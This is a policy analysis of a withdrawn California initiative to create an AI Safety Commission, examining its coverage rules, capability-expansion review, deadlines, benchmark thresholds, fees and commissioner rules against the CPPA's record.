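The AI Safety Commission measure never reached the ballot because its sponsor withdrew it three weeks after he could start collecting signatures. But in the 28-page *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, Oldham (2026) made nearly every decision that the sponsors of Propositions 71 and 24 had faced, and he made some of them better than they did.

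SFist reported that he wrote the text without lawyers or consultants, and some of the mistakes are basic. One clause put the act into effect the day after the vote, but an initiative statute has to wait for the official count, which takes several weeks. Another clause tried to limit the kinds of federal law that could override the act, which no state law can do. A lawyer would probably have caught both mistakes. The worse problems came from expecting a new agency to work much faster than the CPPA did.

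### Whom the measure covered

A company had to pass three tests. It needed either its main frontier AI research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. It had to control an AI system above a "Frontier Capability Threshold," which the commission would define. And it had to meet at least two of these measures of size:

- a value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
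- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a figure the commission chose later
- more than 500 AI employees worldwide

The size test is well designed, because a company needed only two of the six and one outdated number would do little harm.

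The research test is weaker. A developer with its laboratory in Texas and 99 AI employees in California would have been exempt, however many Californians used its products. A covered company could also leave the commission's jurisdiction by moving its research, although it had to give 90 days' notice and the commission could attach conditions. The California Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that companies might change their research and investment in the state in response. The measure already claimed authority over AI systems offered to California users, so the drafter could have covered every developer that met the size test and served Californians.

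The commission's authority also covered only systems over which a company had "exclusive" control, meaning control of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its training, its deployment and its off switch. Two partners that divided these could argue that neither had exclusive control. Adding the words "alone or with others" would close that gap.

The commission had no authority over models whose weights a company had released under an open license, but the company had to assess the release before making it. That is sensible, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

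### Certification and delay

Each covered company would have written a yearly plan for dealing with five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy, and concentration of power. The commission would have certified companies that followed "Demonstrated Best Practices" in all five. A practice would have qualified only if at least one covered company had already adopted it successfully.

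Certification determined how easily a company could carry out a "Capability Expansion," a material increase in what its AI could do, how many people used it or how independently it worked. A certified company gave 14 days' notice and could go ahead unless the commission issued an emergency order. Any other company gave 45 days' notice, and the commission could delay it for up to 180 days if it made four findings:

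- The company's plan was materially inadequate in at least one of the five areas.
- A certified company of comparable scale had shown that better practices were feasible.
- The deficiency created a material risk of harm.
- Delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

The official summary that petition signers would have read, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), mentions only the first condition. According to the summary, the commission can limit an expansion "if company's safety plan is inadequate."

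The second finding is the hardest to make. The commission could not delay any company until it had certified at least one. If all five leading developers tested their agents in equally leaky environments, the commission could not delay any of them for that reason, and a separate clause forbade it to delay the whole industry. Developers would also have had a reason not to improve on their rivals' practices, although the fast track for certified companies would have encouraged them to do so.

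The rule was meant to keep a small agency from stopping an entire industry on the basis of a theory alone, and to make companies with weak protections catch up before they moved ahead. A better version would give the commission other ways to prove that a practice is feasible, such as an independent evaluator's tests or a published technical standard.

In the worst cases, the commission could issue emergency orders, which lasted 14 days and could be extended by up to 60 more after a hearing. Until the commission defined catastrophic harm itself, the main ground for an order was evidence that an AI system had caused or was about to cause one of a few disasters, such as ten deaths or the loss of essential services to more than 100,000 residents for over a day. The commission could also act against an imminent loss of human control or a company that was circumventing required safety controls.

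One exemption could have undone much of this. A company did not have to give notice if it "reasonably" decided, in writing, that a change did not materially increase risk. The commission could audit these decisions, but a wrong one was a violation only if the company had made it in bad faith. The measure should have required companies to send each decision to the commission before making the change, and it should have treated careless mistakes as violations too.

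### The calendar

The commission had to be operational within 180 days. The capability threshold had to be set by regulation, so the measure supplied an interim one. A system met the interim threshold if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, passed professional examinations in three of five fields such as law and medicine, or worked on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. The interim threshold had to end within 150 days after the commission became operational.

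The table sets the measure's own dates beside what happened at the CPPA.

| Days after the vote | AI Safety Commission measure | CPPA |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Companies must have registered with the attorney general | No board yet |
| 134 | – | Officials announce the board |
| 181 | Commission must be operational | Board has not yet met |
| 223 | – | Board first meets, with no employees |
| 331 | Interim threshold ends | First director is about to start |
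| 876 | – | First new rules take effect |

At the CPPA's pace, the commission would have had no threshold for 545 days, or about eighteen months.

Companies that had registered under the interim threshold would have stayed covered until 60 days after the commission published its own definition. New entrants would not have been covered, because there would have been no threshold for them to cross. A start-up that trained its first very large model in the second year, for example, would not have had to register with the state or submit a plan or notice. A company that had illegally refused to register would also have stopped being covered on day 331. It would then have had fewer duties than a company that had complied, though the state could still have penalized it for the earlier refusal.

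Even a perfectly run commission would have struggled to meet the measure's rulemaking deadline. The measure required it to follow the state's ordinary procedure, which takes at least 203 days for a costly rule that the agency revises once. That is 53 days more than the measure allowed.

The commission might have had one way to gain time. Four commissioners could call an emergency review and publish a revised threshold that took effect at once and lasted 180 days. If a court accepted a first definition as a "revision," the commission would have had 330 days after opening to finish a permanent rule. The CPPA's first package took 264 days from formal notice to approval, so at that speed the commission would have had to publish its proposal within 66 days of opening.

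The same problem would have recurred every year. The commission had 90 days to update its threshold whenever AI systems showed abilities materially beyond those the threshold was written for. The ordinary rulemaking procedure takes about 128 days, even for a low-cost rule that needs no revisions. Since the courts treated the CPPA's missed deadline as a breach of a mandatory duty, the commission could have been in breach after every major release.

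Both faults have simple fixes. The interim threshold should last until the permanent one takes effect, which is how the measure already handled its interim definition of a capability expansion. For later updates, the commission could publish new numbers 30 days before they apply and use the full procedure only for new duties.

### Approval by default

If the commission did not object to an expansion within 45 days, the company could go ahead. The measure repeated this rule in several clauses. A company could also ask a court to declare its expansion approved.

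Staff would have had much less than 45 days to draft their assessment of the likely harms. Before objecting, they had to show the company the draft and give it 15 days to reply. If they took a week to weigh the reply, they would have had 23 days to write the draft.

They would also have been busy. Under the interim rules, training a system with more than 10²⁶ operations counted as an expansion, and so did deploying it, so each model could need two notices. If five companies each released a model every two months, there could be 60 notices a year, with about seven open at any time.

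During the first 180 days, the commission might have had no staff. The attorney general could register companies, collect fees and ask for emergency relief against an imminent catastrophe, but could not object to an expansion. Any expansion announced early enough in that period would have gone through unless it threatened a catastrophe. A governor hostile to the agency could have prolonged this gap by leaving seats empty.

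Default approval protects companies from an agency that never answers, and developers would fight hard for it, but it puts the public at risk when the agency is slow. The CPPA's record suggests that delays are likely at the start, when mistakes about powerful new systems would be hardest to spot.

The measure contradicted itself on how staff could stop the 45-day clock. One clause let them do so by requesting more information, while another let the company proceed unless the commission objected. A clearer clause would start the 45 days only when the notice was complete and let the commission extend the period once, by another 45 days, with written reasons. Lower-risk changes could still be approved automatically if the commission did not respond in time. For high-risk changes, the company could ask a court to order a decision within 15 days, but not to order approval.

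### Twenty percent of what?

Until the commission wrote its own criteria, an improvement of 20 percent or more on any of four named benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) was one sign of a capability expansion. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, HumanEval tests programming, MATH uses competition problems, and GSM8K uses grade-school word problems.

A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly cannot improve by 20 percent, because it would have to score 108 percent. If the clause means 20 percentage points, the model would have to score 110 percent. The table also gives an alternative measure, a one-fifth cut in the share of wrong answers.

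| Score now | Score after a 20 percent gain | Score after a 20-point gain | Score after one-fifth fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 84 | 90 | 76 |
| 80 | 96 | 100 | 84 |
| 90 | 108 (impossible) | 110 (impossible) | 92 |
| 97.4 | 117 (impossible) | 117 (impossible) | 97.9 |

Leading models already scored too high for the test to work. They routinely score above 90 percent on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives 97.4 percent as the best single model's score on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. About 6.7 percent of MMLU's official answers are wrong, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93 percent. A model could score higher if it had learned the wrong answers from copies of the test in its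 training data.

Newer tests don't solve the problem for long. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question. By early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so none of them could gain 20 percent either. The report's mathematics section follows two harder tests, FrontierMath and MathArena, instead of GSM8K. The report also warns of bad questions, but the 42 percent error rate it gives for GSM8K shouldn't count as the rate for the whole test. Its chart labels that figure "Precision@50," which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved invalid.

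The clause also did not specify a baseline, so a company could compare a new model with whichever earlier one suited it. It could also release improvements in steps of 19 percent, because the interim criteria did not count cumulative gains.

The other interim criteria would have caught most major releases. They included:

- using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 50 percent more than the company's previous best system, whichever was lower
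- gaining more than five million new California users in six months
- entering a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis for the first time
- letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check

The benchmark test mattered when a company made a model much more capable without using much more computing power, because none of the other criteria measured general ability.

The proposal sensibly let the commission replace the four benchmarks by notice, without full rulemaking, but nobody could replace them before the commission opened. A drafter should describe the kind of test required instead of naming benchmarks in the text. The commission, or an evaluator it hires, would keep the questions secret, compare each model with the company's best earlier one, and replace a test once any model scored 80 percent on it.

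### The money

Registration fees would depend on a company's gross revenue from California: $5 million for a company with more than $1 billion, $1 million for one with $100 million to $1 billion, and $250,000 for one with less. After that, each company would pay a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of its California revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million, which would apply to companies with more than $4 billion.

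Nobody knows how many companies the measure would have covered, and the California Legislative Analyst's Office listed this number among the main uncertainties. The table assumes five companies and uses invented revenues.

| Company | California revenue | Registration fee | Yearly assessment at 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large A | $3 billion | $5 million | $15 million |
| Large B | $3 billion | $5 million | $15 million |
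| Middle C | $400 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Middle D | $400 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Small E | $40 million | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $12.25 million | $34.2 million |

The analyst expected costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year. A more exact estimate could add the cost of 50 engineers, about $15 million, to the CPPA's current budget of $19.7 million, for a total of roughly $35 million. At the highest rate, the assessments would almost cover that cost.

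The commission's funding looks much worse in its early years. Companies could subtract the registration fee from their first assessment, which would therefore bring in only about $22 million of new money. The commission also couldn't calculate assessments until it had adopted a regulation on how to measure California revenue. Until then, it would have had $12.25 million in fees and a possible loan of up to $10 million from the state's general fund, repayable with interest. If that regulation took as long as the CPPA's first rules, the fees and the full loan would have had to last 695 days, which comes to about $11.7 million a year, a third of what the commission needed.

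The commission might not have been able to spend even that. The measure created a fund but did not appropriate the money in it, so legislators would normally have had to approve the spending. The CPPA's fund for fines also lacked an appropriation.

The commission would also have depended on very few companies for its income. In the example, A and B pay 88 percent of the assessments. If A moved its research out of California and the law no longer covered the company, the commission would lose 44 percent of its income while A kept selling to Californians.

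The definition of revenue caused other problems. "California-derived revenue" meant a company's entire gross revenue from California customers, not only its revenue from AI. A large advertising or retail company with a small AI laboratory would have paid the maximum, while a pure AI company with better models might have paid far less. Fines used the same definition. The highest fine was 20 percent of California revenue for as long as the violation lasted, which would have cost company A $150 million for a three-month violation. That money would have gone into the commission's own fund and equaled more than four years of assessments, which gives a company an obvious argument that its judges were biased.

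Several changes would help:

- Guarantee a minimum from the general fund, as Proposition 24 did for the CPPA, so that no company's departure can close the agency. Oldham promised voters that the measure would cost the general fund nothing, and a drafter would have to give up that selling point.
- Appropriate the fund to the commission in the measure itself, without a yearly vote.
- Calculate California revenue at first with the method companies already use for state corporate tax, so that assessments can begin immediately.
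- Let the commission build a reserve equal to one year's costs.
- Charge assessments on AI revenue only, and send fines to the general fund.

The measure rightly let the commission pay specialists more than standard state salaries, an important provision that the CPPA's measure lacked.

### The seven commissioners

The governor would have appointed three commissioners, with the Senate's approval, and the attorney general two. The Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker would have appointed one each. A governor and any one of the other appointers could therefore have chosen a majority, as at the CPPA. The measure required each commissioner to have expertise in a relevant field, whereas Proposition 24 says only that members "should" have it. The commission measure reserved no seats for companies.

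| Rule | CIRM | CPPA | AI Safety Commission measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| Removal | Board can recommend it | At will, by the appointing official | Only for cause, after notice and a chance to reply |
| Financial stakes | Recusal | Ordinary state conflict laws | Barred above $250,000 in one company; recusal below $50,000 |
| Jobs after service | No ban; employees should report job talks | One year, at companies that faced enforcement | Five years, at any covered company |
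| Votes needed to amend | 70 percent of each house | Majority of each house | Two-thirds of each house |

A person with more than $250,000 in shares of one covered company could not serve on the commission. A person with less than $50,000 could, if they disclosed the shares and stayed out of matters involving that company. The measure had no rule for stakes between those figures, so someone with $150,000 in shares was neither disqualified nor listed among those who could serve. Former employees of a covered company had to sell anything above $50,000, which suggests that Oldham meant the $50,000 limit to apply to everyone, but he didn't write that into the measure.

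The lower limit was also too loose. A commissioner could own $49,000 in each of five developers, stay out of every case, and still vote on general rules that affected the value of all five stakes. A ban on shares in any covered company, with an exception for broad funds, would remove both problems.

The five-year ban on working for developers after leaving the commission was much stronger than the CPPA's. It covered every developer, not only those that had faced enforcement, and the penalty for breaking it was a misdemeanor charge and loss of the pay. The measure also barred from the commission anyone who, in the previous three years, had held a senior job at a covered company or earned more than $100,000 from one in a year. A former laboratory scientist who served one six-year term would therefore have had to spend at least 14 years away from the leading developers. Few such scientists would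 accept that, and the commission needed them. A two-year ban after service would protect the public nearly as well.

The measure allowed commissioners to be removed only for neglect, malfeasance, incapacity or "bias favoring regulated entities." Fixed grounds would have protected a commissioner in Vinhcent Le's position, whom a speaker could replace without giving a reason. The bias ground is weak because an official could call almost any lenient vote biased, and because it left out bias against regulated entities. The measure also didn't say who could remove a commissioner. A repaired clause would let the appointing official do so with the Senate's agreement, and would state that a policy disagreement is not a cause for removal.

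**Terms.** The state constitution appears to limit most terms set by statute to four years, so the six-year terms were open to challenge. The measure called the terms "staggered" but set no shorter first terms. The commissioners could draw lots to stagger them, with two leaving after one year, two after two years, two after three and one after four.

The measure set no deadline for appointments, no rule for vacancies and no quorum. If the governor had left three seats empty, the other four commissioners would all have had to agree to call an emergency review of the threshold, and one recusal would have blocked it. The governor could have requested a review alone, but a governor who was stalling the agency would have been unlikely to. Standby members and a 60-day limit on vacancies would prevent this.

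### The companion measure

On the same day, Oldham withdrew a second initiative, 25-0033, which would have put its commission inside the state Department of Justice. The department could have used all of the commission's powers until the commission was fully operational, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). That would have removed the period of up to six months in the AI Safety Commission measure when nobody could object to an expansion. It would also have avoided the CPPA's early difficulty in borrowing the attorney general's lawyers, since the commission and the lawyers would have been in the same department.

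Companies would have had to get the commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026). Under such a rule, a company normally can't proceed until the agency responds, so developers would have pressed for a fast and well-staffed commission.

| Provision | AI Safety Commission measure (25-0034) | Companion measure (25-0033) |
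|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment | Up to 0.5 percent of California revenue, at most $20 million | 1 to 2 percent of California revenue |
| Highest company fine | 20 percent of California revenue during the violation | 100 percent of annual gross revenue, for violations left uncorrected |
| Highest fine for an executive | $1 million per violation | $10 million per violation |
| Start-up cost to the general fund | A loan of up to $10 million | Millions to tens of millions of dollars |

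Company A in the example above would have paid $30 million to $60 million a year if the companion measure covered it. The percentages were high enough to make a long court fight worthwhile for any large developer.

The companion measure's coverage was its worst feature. It regulated only nonprofits and public benefit corporations, and a business becomes a public benefit corporation by choice. Developers that had committed to serving the public would therefore have faced heavy fees and fines that competitors without that commitment avoided. Some companies would probably have changed their legal form to escape. The official descriptions differ on who was covered. The attorney general's summary refers to companies incorporated under California law, while the analyst mentions a "California nexus," which could include a company incorporated in Delaware.

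A drafter could combine the two by adopting the companion's interim powers but not its coverage. The Department of Justice would exercise all of the new commission's powers until four commissioners had taken office and the director had started work, and would then transfer the staff it had hired to the commission.

### Repairing the law after the vote

Legislators could have amended the AI Safety Commission measure by a two-thirds vote of each house, if the change furthered the measure's purposes. Any amendment "narrowing coverage, weakening enforcement, reducing Commission authority, or limiting mitigation requirements" would also have needed the voters' approval.

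This clause had two advantages over those in Propositions 71 and 24. It did not mention the governor's signature, so legislators could have overridden a veto, which takes the same two-thirds vote. It also specified which changes were off limits, so judges would not have had to infer them from the measure's general purposes alone.

Most of the repairs would have strengthened the commission, so legislators could have made them without a public vote. They could have removed the 150-day limit on the interim threshold, lengthened the 45-day review or covered developers based in other states. But each change would have needed 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Fourteen senators could have stopped a change the commission had requested. Under Proposition 24, a simple majority can pass that kind of change.

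Other fixes would have needed a statewide vote or a risky argument in court. Cutting the job ban from five years to two might count as weakening enforcement. Removing job losses from the commission's duties so that it could concentrate on safety would clearly reduce its authority, as would closing the commission if federal law took over its work.

Legislators correct an ordinary bill several times before it becomes law. SB 813, a bill to create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, passed the Senate 31 to 7. Its author amended it again on June 16, 2026, and the committee analysis for a hearing two weeks later listed more proposed amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Oldham amended his text once, five weeks after filing it, and no legislative committee had to examine it.

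A better amendment clause would let a simple majority of the Legislature strengthen the commission or, at the commission's request, correct a deadline, definition or drafting error. A two-thirds majority could reduce the commission's powers, but only to carry out a recommendation that the State Auditor had published at least 90 days earlier. Any other reduction would still need voter approval. The measure scheduled no outside audit, so the drafter would have to add one.
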